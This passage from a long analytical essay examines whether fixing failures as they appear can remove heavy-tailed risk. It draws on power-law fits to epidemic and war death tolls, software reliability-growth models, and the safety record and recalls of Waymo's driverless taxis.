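where *L* is the smallest toll they counted and *H* is the cap. With *H* at 7.7 billion, the world's population in 2020, this changes the Black Death's estimated 137.5 million deaths to about 138.7 million. A toll of 1 billion becomes 1.07 billion, but 7 billion becomes 18.5 billion, and the death of everyone becomes infinity. The converted tolls have no upper limit, so Cirillo and Taleb could fit a power-law tail to them. They then translated the fitted curve back into actual deaths and calculated its mean, which they called the "shadow mean" because it isn't directly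 visible in the data.

For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, the shadow mean is 20.1 million deaths, compared with a recorded average of 13.9 million. For wars with more than 145,000 deaths, adjusted for world population growth, the shadow mean is 36.9 million, about twice the recorded average of 17.7 million. The average of past events is usually too low because a few enormous events raise the true mean, and most records are too short to include enough of them. The average of 100 rounds of the St Petersburg game is usually too low for the same reason.

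Historical death tolls are also unreliable. The usual figure for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China is 13 million deaths, but Cirillo and Taleb thought the true number could be ten times smaller. To test whether errors in the tolls mattered for epidemics, they made 10,000 copies of their data and changed each toll at random by up to 20%. Every copy still gave an α below 1. This shows that moderate errors have little effect, but the test leaves out the larger uncertainty that comes from having only 25 events in the tail. It also depends on a power law being the right kind of curve.

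Álvaro Corral questioned that assumption in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020). He fitted the same 72 epidemics with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve. This distribution has a finite mean even without a cap. Data he simulated from it looked almost the same as the real record in every test Cirillo and Taleb had used. A power law described the 21 largest epidemics about as well, but the log-normal was significantly better once he included smaller ones. The estimated α also kept rising as he raised the threshold, as it would for log-normal data.

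This matters for whether the mean is infinite, but it makes little difference to the first premise, because under either curve most of the expected harm comes from epidemics worse than any in 2,400 years of records. With Corral's log-normal and a cap of 7.7 billion deaths, about one epidemic in 80 would be deadlier than the Black Death, the worst on record, and those epidemics would account for about 81% of all expected deaths. With Cirillo and Taleb's power law, the equivalent share is nearly 90%, counting only epidemics above 200,000 deaths.

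The result for wars is similar. If a war can kill at most the world's population, Cirillo and Taleb's fit implies that about 87% of expected deaths come from wars deadlier than the Second World War, which killed an estimated 73 million people.

These shares assume that the fitted curves continue far beyond the data. If no epidemic could kill more than a billion people, the share in Corral's model would fall from 81% to about 70%. The fit for wars predicts about three conflicts as deadly as the Second World War, but the record contains only one. Chance would produce a shortfall that large about one time in five, so the shortfall is only weak evidence that the real tail is thinner. The first premise is plausible for wars and pandemics, but it depends on events that nobody has observed.

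### Whether a few sources dominate

If most expected harm comes from the largest events, that may seem a reason to concentrate on preventing a few particular disasters. Tobias Baumann's post *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* considers a version of this idea. It argues that the severity of wars and natural disasters tends to follow a power law, and that if future suffering does too, most of it may come from a few rare scenarios in which things go very wrong. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering, Baumann thought the worst outcomes could easily account for most future suffering, but was unsure how concentrated it would be.

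The Center replied that even a very unequal distribution can have many important sources. In the United States in 2019, the top 1% of earners received only about 6% of all income, and the top 20% together received half. Wealth was more concentrated, with the richest 1% owning 35% of it in 2007, but that group contained millions of people who had made their money in many different ways. Just 135 words account for half of all the words used in a large collection of American English texts, but 135 separate sources of suffering would still be a lot to prevent. The Center added that a measure that slightly reduces many risks could prevent more suffering than one aimed at the worst few.

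Deaths from epidemics are much more concentrated than American wealth. Five of the 72 epidemics on Cirillo and Taleb's list caused about 87% of the deaths: the Black Death, the Plague of Justinian, the 1918 influenza, HIV/AIDS and the plague pandemic that began in 1855. Three of the five were plague, which caused more than 60% of all deaths on the list. Better plague control after the Plague of Justinian could have prevented the other two.

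The Center is therefore right that one cannot tell from the sizes of disasters how many causes they have. If the largest disasters share a cause, one successful fix can remove a large part of the tail. But if each has a different cause, people may need to find dozens of fixes, most of them for disasters that have not yet happened.

### What a short record can establish about α

The precision of an estimate of α depends on the number of events in the tail, which is usually much smaller than the number in the whole record. For a simple power law with *n* such events, the standard error of α is about α/√*n*. If the true α is 1, a sample of 25 events will typically give a 95% range of about 0.6 to 1.4. With 100 events the range is about 0.8 to 1.2, and with 400 it is about 0.9 to 1.1.

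The range of α estimated from 25 events is too wide to settle the first premise. If α is 1.4, events more than 100 times the minimum size account for about 16% of expected harm. If α is 1 or less and the cap on event size is very high, they account for most of it. Including smaller events enlarges the sample but doesn't necessarily help, because those events may not follow the same curve, as Corral found with epidemics.

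A short record also makes it hard to know whether a correction has worked. After 1945, governments created new institutions and alliances, partly to prevent another world war. Clauset found that large wars, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, occurred about once every 6.2 years from 1823 to 1939 and once every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. But when he simulated histories in which the underlying risk never changed, 62% of them contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the later one. The institutions may have worked very well, but he estimated that the post-war pattern would have to continue for about another 100 years before it became statistically distinguishable from luck.

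The growth rate of a pandemic is easier to measure than the average death toll of pandemics. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, pointed out that the number of deaths can have an infinite mean even though the growth rate that produces it has a thin tail. Health officials may be able to estimate the growth rate of a new outbreak within weeks, but a small error in it still has a large effect on the forecast. Cases that grow continuously at 12% a day for 60 days end up more than three times as numerous as cases that grow at 10%.

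How events grow can also suggest where a tail might end. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) examined yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008. They found that a war's yearly deaths were about as likely to rise tenfold from one year to the next as to fall tenfold. However, civil wars tended to become less intense once they were very large, which limited their final size, while wars between states showed a persistent risk of further escalation. The study used 1,415 yearly changes from 188 civil wars but only 97 from 18 wars between states. The civil war data therefore contain far more observations than there are very large wars. The evidence for a limit is strongest for civil wars, which have historically been smaller than wars between states.

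## What correction removes when failures have many separate causes

Wentworth's second premise is that iterative correction removes only causes that have already produced failures. Even if this is true, correction could still remove most of the harm, because the causes that produce failures soonest are usually the ones that produce them most often. The remaining harm depends on how many kinds of failure there are, how often each occurs and how much harm it does.

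### A model of finding and fixing

Suppose that each kind of failure strikes at random, at an average rate of λ times a year, and does harm *s* each time. Engineers fix it completely when they first see it, and the fix changes nothing else. The chance that a kind has not yet appeared after time *T*, and so remains in place, is e^(−λ*T*), where e is about 2.718. Adding up the expected harm from every kind gives

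residual harm after time *T* = sum of λ*s*e^(−λ*T*).

Here is how this works for three kinds of failure, with ten years of correction:

| Average time between failures | Harm per failure | Chance it is still there after 10 years | Expected harm per year at the start | Expected harm per year after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 0.005% | 1 | 0.00005 |
| 10 years | 10 | 37% | 1 | 0.37 |
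| 100 years | 100 | 90% | 1 | 0.90 |

The number of failures falls by 96%, from 1.11 a year to about 0.05, but expected harm falls by only 58%. Most of the remaining harm comes from the kind of failure that happens once a century, which the engineers have probably never seen.

*T* measures experience, not calendar time. A hundred identical factories that share what they learn gain a hundred years of experience every year.

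Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, used the same model for software, counting failures without regard to harm. They wanted to know how often a program could still fail after a given amount of use. Engineers have probably found the frequent faults already, and the very rare ones add little to the failure rate, so the worst faults are those in between. A fault contributes λe^(−λ*T*) to the expected failure rate. The slope of this expression is (1 − λ*T*)e^(−λ*T*), which is zero when λ = 1/*T*, so the worst fault is one that appears on average once in time *T*. It contributes 1/(e*T*), and no other fault can contribute more. A program that starts with *N* faults therefore has an expected failure rate of at most

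*N*/(e*T*).

A program with 100 faults should fail at most 3.7 times a year after ten years of use, and at most once every 27 years after a thousand years. This bound requires an estimate of the number of faults but no record of past failures. It doesn't predict when or whether anyone will find a particular fault.

A similar limit applies to harm. If the harms of all the kinds of failure add up to *S*, residual harm is at most *S*/(e*T*). So if there are finitely many kinds and each does finite harm, correction eventually removes nearly all of the expected harm, and the dispute is about how long that takes. Bishop and Bloomfield also considered the opposite extreme, a program with infinitely many infinitely small faults. Testing and fixing such a program would never change its failure rate.

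### A billion test miles

The number of kinds can matter more than their combined frequency. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk by an engineer who specialises in the safety of self-driving cars, compared two imaginary cases. In both, a car meets one dangerous surprise per million miles, and its maker tests it for a billion miles, which Koopman equated to about 25 round trips on every road in the world. In one case there are 100 kinds of surprise and in the other there are 100,000, all equally common. The model gives these results:

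| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Each kind appears once every | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Share of kinds found in a billion miles | over 99.99% | 1% |
| Miles between surprises afterwards | 22 billion | 1.01 million |
| Testing needed to make surprises ten times rarer | 230 million miles | 230 billion miles |

With 100 kinds of surprise, each would turn up about ten times during the test if nobody fixed it, so the maker has plenty of chances to find them all. With 100,000 kinds, the maker fixes about 1,000 of them and the car is barely safer than before. Bishop and Bloomfield's bound doesn't help in the second case, because it allows a surprise every 27,000 miles, far more often than surprises occurred at the start.

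Koopman calls this the heavy tail ceiling. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, a summary of his position, concludes that a "simplistic drive/fail/fix development process" might never achieve acceptable safety. The ceiling depends on scale, since 230 billion miles is only about a month of driving in the United States. But engineers would have to learn from a large fleet's failures on public roads. Each kind of failure has to occur once before they can fix it, so finding all 100,000 kinds means 100,000 dangerous surprises.

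A company does not know in advance which case it is in, but it can find out from its records. *STADS* (2018) treats finding bugs like finding new species in a forest and uses a method that Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes. The method estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind as the share of failures so far that were the only one of their kind. In a billion miles without fixes, each of Koopman's cars would have about 1,000 surprises. For the car with 100 kinds of surprise, almost every one would be a repeat, so the estimate would be close to zero. For the car with 100,000 kinds, about 990 would be one-offs, so the estimate would be 99%.

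Fixing every kind of failure as soon as it appeared would hide this difference, because no kind could appear twice. To see it, the company would have to keep testing an uncorrected copy or track whether new kinds of failure were becoming rarer. The method also estimates only how often new kinds will appear, not how much harm they will do.

### When rarer kinds do more harm

In Koopman's model, all surprises are equally common and equally harmful. Connecting the model to heavy-tailed sizes requires letting both the rates and the harms vary.

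Bishop and Bloomfield considered faults whose rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. For example, as many faults strike between once a year and once a decade as between once a decade and once a century. The density of faults at rate λ is *k*/λ, which puts about 2.3*k* faults in each tenfold band. Multiplying this density by λe^(−λ*T*) and integrating over all rates gives a failure rate of *k*/*T* after operating time *T*, so doubling the operating time halves the failure rate. This was the most favourable pattern they examined. For faults spread over five orders of magnitude, the failure rate is about a quarter of their worst-case bound.

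The next step is not in their paper. Suppose that rarer kinds do more harm, according to the rule

*s* = *c*λ^(−1/α), where *c* is a constant.

A failure then does more harm than *x* only if its rate is below (*c*/*x*)^α, and all the kinds below that rate together strike *k*(*c*/*x*)^α times a year. Before any correction, the sizes of failures therefore follow a power law with tail exponent α. The residual harm after time *T* is the sum of *kc*λ^(−1/α)e^(−λ*T*) over all rates. For α above 1, this equals

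a constant × *T*^−(1−1/α).

| α | Experience needed to halve residual harm | Experience needed to cut it by 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8 times as much | 32 times as much |
| 2 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 1.5 | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 1.1 | about 2,000 times | 100 billion times |

An industry that has been correcting failures for ten years would halve the remaining harm by year 28 if α is 3, by year 80 if α is 1.5, and by about year 20,000 if α is 1.1. The number of failures would halve by year 20 whatever the value of α.

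The exponent, 1 − 1/α, is the same as in the earlier formula for the share of harm that comes from the rarest events. After time *T*, correction has dealt with most kinds of failure that occur more often than once in *T*, so the remaining harm is roughly the harm from rarer kinds.

If α is 1 or less and nothing limits the size of a failure, residual harm starts out infinite and stays infinite. If failures have a maximum size, residual harm is finite and correction can reduce it. Suppose the worst kind of failure occurs once in 10,000 years and no kind is rarer or larger. With α = 1, residual harm is 36% lower after a century of correction than after a decade, and 71% lower after a thousand years. With α = 0.5, the reductions are only 4% and 27%. Correction becomes effective at about the time the worst kind of failure is expected to occur, so that failure may happen first.

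### If the fixes are imperfect

These results assume that engineers notice every failure, identify its cause, fix it at once and add no new faults. They also assume that people keep using the system in the same way, that each fix does not affect other kinds of failure, and that someone survives each failure to make the fix.

Bishop and Bloomfield examined what happens when some of these assumptions fail. If engineers need to see a fault *d* times before they can diagnose it, the bound becomes *d* times higher. If a fix introduces a new fault, that fault has not yet been through any use, but after enough further use its bound is nearly the same as that of the fault it replaced. If people start using the program in a new way, its failure rate jumps and then falls again.

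Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, were more worried about bad fixes. They pointed out that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can reduce a system's reliability. They thought that, without other evidence, only a long run without failure after a fix could justify confidence in it. The two positions are compatible, because Bishop and Bloomfield described a long-run average, while Littlewood and Strigini asked whether a safety-critical program is fit to use today.

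A delay between the first failure and the fix can also allow more harm. In *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) noted that cars in a fleet share software defects and may meet the same unusual conditions at the same time, such as a leap second, a wildfire or pedestrians in Halloween costumes. A new kind of failure could then strike many cars before anyone can fix it. More recently, Koopman added in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that retraining a machine-learning system on examples of a failure may not fix that failure.

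Bishop and Bloomfield compared their bound with records from several real programs. In an experiment with three versions of a program that contained 31 known faults between them, most of the times between failures were longer than the bound. The only time far below it came from a fault that a correction had introduced. Telephone switches in the field sometimes ran more than ten times as long between failures as the bound predicted, but did worse when engineers installed them at new sites. These results are encouraging but not a strict test, because for the field data the researchers assumed that the total number of faults was about 1.5 times the number already found. Much of the evidence also came from mass-produced systems, for which the bound's assumptions are most likely to hold.

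### How rare software faults are

The best-known evidence of very rare faults is Edward Adams's 1984 analysis of design errors that IBM's customers reported between 1975 and 1980. According to Littlewood and Strigini, about a third of the faults in these large systems each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, described the data slightly differently, saying that a third of the *reports* concerned faults this rare. He inferred that testing could find only the faults behind at most two-thirds of failures. That does not follow if a third of the faults, rather than a third of the reports, were this rare. In a program with 100 faults, 33 that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years would together cause one about every 150 years. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of fixing faults before they cause trouble comes from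 fixing a fairly small number of frequent ones, which people find early. This supports Littlewood and Strigini's reading.

Adams's data therefore suggest that correction works well for ordinary software, because a third of the faults cause failures too rarely to matter much. These faults would matter a great deal if they were also the most harmful, but the figures quoted by Littlewood and Strigini and by Ladkin give only their frequency. They would also matter more if the software had many users. On 10,000 machines, those 33 faults would cause 66 failures a year, enough to do real harm but also enough for engineers to start finding the faults.

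Littlewood and Strigini also published a record of a command and control program as testers removed its faults. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units. Both would have grown by the same factor if the faults' failure rates had been evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, so this program must have had more rare faults than an even spread would give. By Bishop and Bloomfield's bound, it started with at least 191 faults, so if each failure led testers to remove one, at least 61 remained after the 130th failure.

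The program's failure rate fell roughly as *T*^−0.53, which is slower than *T*^−1. If failures with α = 1.5 followed the same pattern, halving the residual harm would take about 50 times as much experience instead of eight times as much.

Fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs to find failures, provides some support for an even spread. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a seven-day experiment in which the amount of code the fuzzer reached grew roughly with the logarithm of time, and other work in which the number of bugs found rose in proportion to the code reached. Together, these results imply that each tenfold increase in testing time finds about the same number of new bugs, as an even spread predicts. The evidence is indirect because the two results come from different studies and the generated inputs are not those of ordinary users.

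Bishop and Bloomfield's later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, cited research suggesting that fault rates follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the rates form a bell curve. Corral fitted the same kind of distribution to epidemics. A log-normal distribution could reconcile the two findings. From common faults to rare ones, the number of faults in each tenfold band of rates would rise to a peak and then fall. Failures would decline slowly at first, as in the command and control system, then at about the rate of an even spread near the peak, and faster after that. Very rare kinds of fault would therefore run out sooner than the power-law model assumes. But this evidence concerns software faults, and the situations a car may encounter on the road need not follow the same curve.

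### A trillion corner cases

Wentworth expected a huge number of kinds of failure for a different reason. In *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, he imagined a car with 100 subsystems, any six of which could interact in a new way to cause a problem. He counted 100^6, or one trillion, places where problems could occur. If 30% of a car's problems were like this, he argued, engineers could spend millions of hours fixing them and "never even make a dent".

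The count is too high because it includes the same six subsystems in different orders and lets one subsystem appear more than once. There are about 1.2 billion distinct sets of six, which is still far too many to fix one at a time. Suppose the car has a problem on one trip in 100, and 30% of the problems are spread evenly over these sets. Each set would cause a problem about once in 400 billion trips, and fixing a million sets would remove less than 0.1% of the car's problems. Fixing the other 70% of problems would still reduce the rate from one trip in 100 to about one in 330.

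A commenter objected that a large number of possible failures "doesn't make them likely, just numerous". He said the car's real mistakes look more like classifying a woman holding a bicycle as a woman riding one. Someone replied that engineers with problems like that have not started on the long tail. Both could be right at different stages of a car's development.

The commenter's point about likelihood is easy to underestimate. Suppose that problems arise only when at least six subsystems are in an unusual state at once, and that each is in such a state on 1% of trips, independently of the others. Six or more would then be in an unusual state together on about one trip in 1,900. If engineers reduced the 1% to 0.1%, this would happen on about one trip in 900 million. There would still be 1.2 billion possible interactions, but the engineers would not have had to examine any of them.

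Real conditions are not independent, however, and a combination of entirely ordinary things can be dangerous. Koopman's example is a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, a car should stop, wait for the person to cross and then go. If the person is a construction worker holding the sign up, the car should stay where it is until the worker turns the sign round. Making stop signs, poles and pedestrians individually easier to recognise would not solve this. Most combinations, though, need no attention. Koopman, Kane and Black gave the example of an icy road with a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian, which they count as an edge case only if the combination has some new effect that the system cannot already handle. The number of combinations is therefore a poor guide to the number of kinds of failure, which only testing or experience can show.

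### The limits of testing

Testing can also show too little about a system that is already very reliable. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a program has run for time *t* without failing, and there is no other reason to trust it, it has an even chance of failing within the next *t*. A common requirement for critical systems in airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To have even odds of another billion hours without failure, testers would first need to run the system for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. The requirement is not excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have roughly a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years.

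The same problem arises with self-driving cars. In 2016, American drivers had one fatality per 85 million miles. Koopman, Kane and Black calculated that a self-driving car would need to drive 255 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe, or 403 million miles if one death occurred. They would restart the count after every fix that could affect safety, unless separate evidence showed that the fix had done no damage. A company that keeps fixing its cars may therefore make them safer but never drive enough miles between fixes to prove it.

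Starting with fewer faults helps, because Bishop and Bloomfield's bound is proportional to *N*. Ladkin reported that a 100,000-line smart-card security program by the company Praxis had 0.04 known defects per thousand lines, or about four in all. But even with four faults, the bound does not fall to one failure in a billion hours until the program has run for about 1.5 billion hours. The true failure rate could be much lower, but testing alone would not show this.

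Ladkin took the work of Littlewood and Strigini to mean that testing could find only faults that cause a failure at least once in about 100,000 hours, and called this "a hard mathematical limit". Littlewood and Strigini rejected that kind of reading in a 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, saying that they had never proposed a fixed number and that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. With such tests, the main doubt is whether the simulation and the method of checking its results are correct. Koopman, Kane and Black added that engineers who have a simulator must still work out which rare situations to simulate. Correcting a program until it passes a set of tests removes only the bugs that those tests can find.

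This does not rule out very reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini mentioned the US Bell telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990. The company could show this only because so many switches had been in service for so long.

### Reaching the threshold

Shah argued that a product becomes valuable once its failure rate falls below a threshold. If so, correction does not have to remove every fault. He gave three reasons for such thresholds. Some failures are too dangerous to accept, as with cars. A low failure rate can still be a nuisance at scale, since a car that breaks down every 10,000 miles will strand many drivers several times a year. And people cannot build on a product that keeps failing. Shah said he would not use Google Docs if it had a 0.1% chance of failing to save his work. Once a product crosses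 the threshold, people invest in it, which reduces the failure rate further. Wentworth agreed with this account. He said lawsuits would have put the large technology companies, Shah's example of successful correction, out of business years ago if even one in a hundred of their bugs had killed somebody.

Whether testing can reach the threshold depends on how the rates of the separate causes are spread. In Shah's example, a product wins nearly all of its potential market when its failure rate falls a hundredfold. If the causes' rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, this takes 100 times as much experience, which a successful company may well accumulate. Koopman's car with 100 kinds of surprise would need 460 million miles to improve a hundredfold, and the car with 100,000 kinds would need 460 billion.

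Whether a product is reliable enough to be valuable depends mostly on how often it fails, but the risk also depends on how badly it fails. With evenly spread rates, 100 times as much experience removes 99% of failures whatever α is. It removes 78% of the expected harm per use if α is 1.5, but only 34% if α is 1.1. Customers could reasonably see such a product as much improved and start using it far more. If they used it 100 times as much, it would fail as many times per year as before, but with α = 1.1 the expected harm per year would be 66 times as high.

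## The record of driverless cars

Wentworth and Koopman both used self-driving cars as a leading example of a long tail, and in 2020 Wentworth thought such cars would be worth little as long as someone had to sit at the wheel. Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary, now runs driverless taxis in several American cities. According to Waymo (2026), they cover more than 4 million miles a week. They crash far less often than human drivers, but they have kept making some mistakes after the company said it had fixed them.

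### Crashes compared with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its safety page, Waymo compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance, whoever was at fault:

| Type of crash | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction |
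|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 440 | about 80 | 82% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The approximate counts are calculated from the published rates and percentages. A count of three can vary a lot by chance, so the true reduction in the first row could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

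The human benchmark comes from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers counted only passenger vehicles, excluded freeways, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They also counted the vehicles involved in crashes instead of the crashes themselves, which gives the right rate to compare with a Waymo car's. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed after 100 miles.

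People fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human benchmark for injury crashes. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct the benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes those two comparisons slightly unfavourable to its cars. But the human figures include drunk drivers and old cars, and the researchers could not match human and Waymo driving by time of day. Old cars seem to explain little of the gap. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for all human drivers, and 90% fewer than for people driving recent models.

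Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published a peer-reviewed comparison covering 56.7 million miles in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. Waymo's updates apply the same methods to almost five times as many miles, so the journal's reviewers did not see about four-fifths of the current data. Outsiders can check the rest because Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes, which it must report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety.

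### What the mileage can show about deaths

Waymo does not compare deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Koopman's estimate of the risk of dying in a car crash works out to about one death per 97 million miles. At that rate, 271 million miles of ordinary driving would involve about 2.8 deaths, with a 6% chance of none. Even a record with no deaths would therefore fall just short of the usual 95% standard for showing that Waymo's cars were safer. This national rate is also a poor match for city streets, because it includes freeways and country roads.

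The total mileage also combines many versions of the software, whereas Koopman, Kane and Black would restart the count after each safety-related fix. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would have to run one version for about 73 weeks without a death to show that it was at least as safe as the national average.

Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated their system in place of each driver. It avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are good evidence about the kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers already cause, but they cannot reveal a kind that only a driverless car would cause.

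### The school-bus violations

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained why its cars had sometimes stopped for these buses and then driven on. The software had a feature to keep the cars from blocking buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users, and it could now treat a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way and move it. The first known case occurred on 22 September. The fault therefore came from a software update, a danger that Littlewood and Strigini had warned about.

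NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October in response to media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, and the company installed a fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

A week later the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented, and asked whether the company would stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). In one Austin incident, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo declined to suspend its service and said that the recent fixes were sufficient, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to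 fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported. On 10 December it filed a recall of 3,067 cars. The cars already had the new software, so the recall formally recorded the defect and required no further work. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault and no collisions.

The violations continued, and by mid-January 2026 the district had counted 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, described one of them in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past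 the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus while it was stopped.

This incident had a different cause from the one in the recall report. At least two kinds of failure led cars to pass stopped school buses, and a perfect fix for the first would have left the second in place.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall worked. The agency said that a majority of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. The fix clearly did not end the violations, but it may have reduced them. Only eight weeks passed between the first known case and the end of the installation, while almost a year passed between the end of the installation and the query. If the cars had kept passing buses at the same weekly rate, roughly 80% of the incidents would have come after the fix, even allowing for the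 summer holidays. NHTSA's "majority" could be more or less than 80%.

Waymo responded that it had received no school-bus citations since March, St-Pierre (2026) reported in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*. Koopman argued in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the recorded violations were probably a small part of the total, because many places do not have enforcement cameras on their buses. But those cameras were also missing before March, so unless enforcement has become weaker, the absence of new citations is some evidence of improvement. Any improvement came several months after the first violation, and after at least one fix had failed.

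### Closed lanes and hand signals

Other faults followed a similar course. In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Its cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. On 19 November it filed a recall that appears to cover its entire driverless fleet of 4,488 cars. At the end of the month it was still working on a permanent fix and keeping the cars off freeways.

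Waymo filed a second recall the same day, over how its cars respond to people directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a car followed an officer's directions, the officer was then briefly obstructed, and a collision resulted. Waymo had finished updating the software to address this on 6 November.

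The crash comparison does not count the closed-lane incidents, because none caused a collision and it excludes freeways. It also does not count a car driving past a school bus without hitting anyone. Despite the 95% reduction, the cars could therefore have many dangerous behaviors that have not yet hurt anyone, and such behaviors are among the best available warning signs of serious crashes.

### Why a fix may fail

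Training a car on more school buses may not fix the way it mishandles them. Koopman cites a *Wired* article from March 2026 about a school district that tried, without success, to help Waymo train its cars to handle school buses. He suspects the difficulty comes from end-to-end learning, in which one system learns to turn sensor readings directly into driving decisions. Such a system may have no separate rule for school buses that engineers could correct. They have to find training examples that will change what it has learned, and it can be hard to tell which ones will. The examples must also teach the car to tell similar scenes apart, such as Koopman's fixed and hand-held stop signs.

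Koopman presents this as speculation, and it doesn't fit the two known causes very well. Waymo's recall report describes a new prediction method interfering with an older feature, and the NTSB describes a human error.

A growing fleet encounters rare situations more often, even if its software stays the same. At 4 million miles a week, something that happens once in 100 million miles comes up about twice a year. With five times as many cars, it would come up every five weeks. New cities also have different driving customs, such as the "Pittsburgh left", in which a driver turns left in front of oncoming traffic just as the light changes. But a larger fleet also gives engineers more experience to learn from, so incidents can appear in the news more often while the risk per mile falls.

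Koopman thinks the industry has already accepted that it cannot train for every rare case and relies on remote staff for the rest. Wentworth had doubted that a remote supervisor could react quickly enough to prevent a crash. Waymo partly avoids this problem by having the car request help, and in the January incident the car had stopped before doing so. However, the car has to detect that it needs help, and Koopman points out that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The remote assistant also has to understand the scene, have enough time and control to resolve the problem, and give the right answer.

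### Failures shared by a whole fleet

A single car crash can do only limited harm. A taxi carries a few people at ordinary road speeds, and even a collision with a crowded bus would kill dozens of people at most, whereas a war or an epidemic can kill millions. Although there are many rare kinds of crash, the number of deaths per crash is probably not very heavy-tailed. Crashes of a kind that has never happened before are therefore unlikely to account for most of the expected deaths, and a company that prevents the common kinds can prevent much of the harm.

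The limit on the damage from one crash does not limit the damage a whole fleet can do at once. Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, but Waymo estimated that all 3,067 recalled cars had the school-bus fault. Shared software also makes repairs much faster, and Waymo updated them all in less than two weeks. Whether shared software helps or hurts depends on how much damage a fault can do before the company notices it.

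Even without a software fault, a power cut could affect a whole fleet, because traffic lights across a city would go dark and many cars might request remote help at once. Koopman warns that companies need enough remote staff for such a surge. If 50 assistants each took a minute per request and 1,000 cars requested help at the same moment, the last car would wait about 20 minutes. Stopping is usually safe for one car, but hundreds of stopped cars could block ambulances and fire engines when a city most needs them. Koopman says that companies should also plan for hurricanes and earthquakes before experiencing one. If they wait to learn from the first, the entire local fleet may fail together.

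### How much correction contributed

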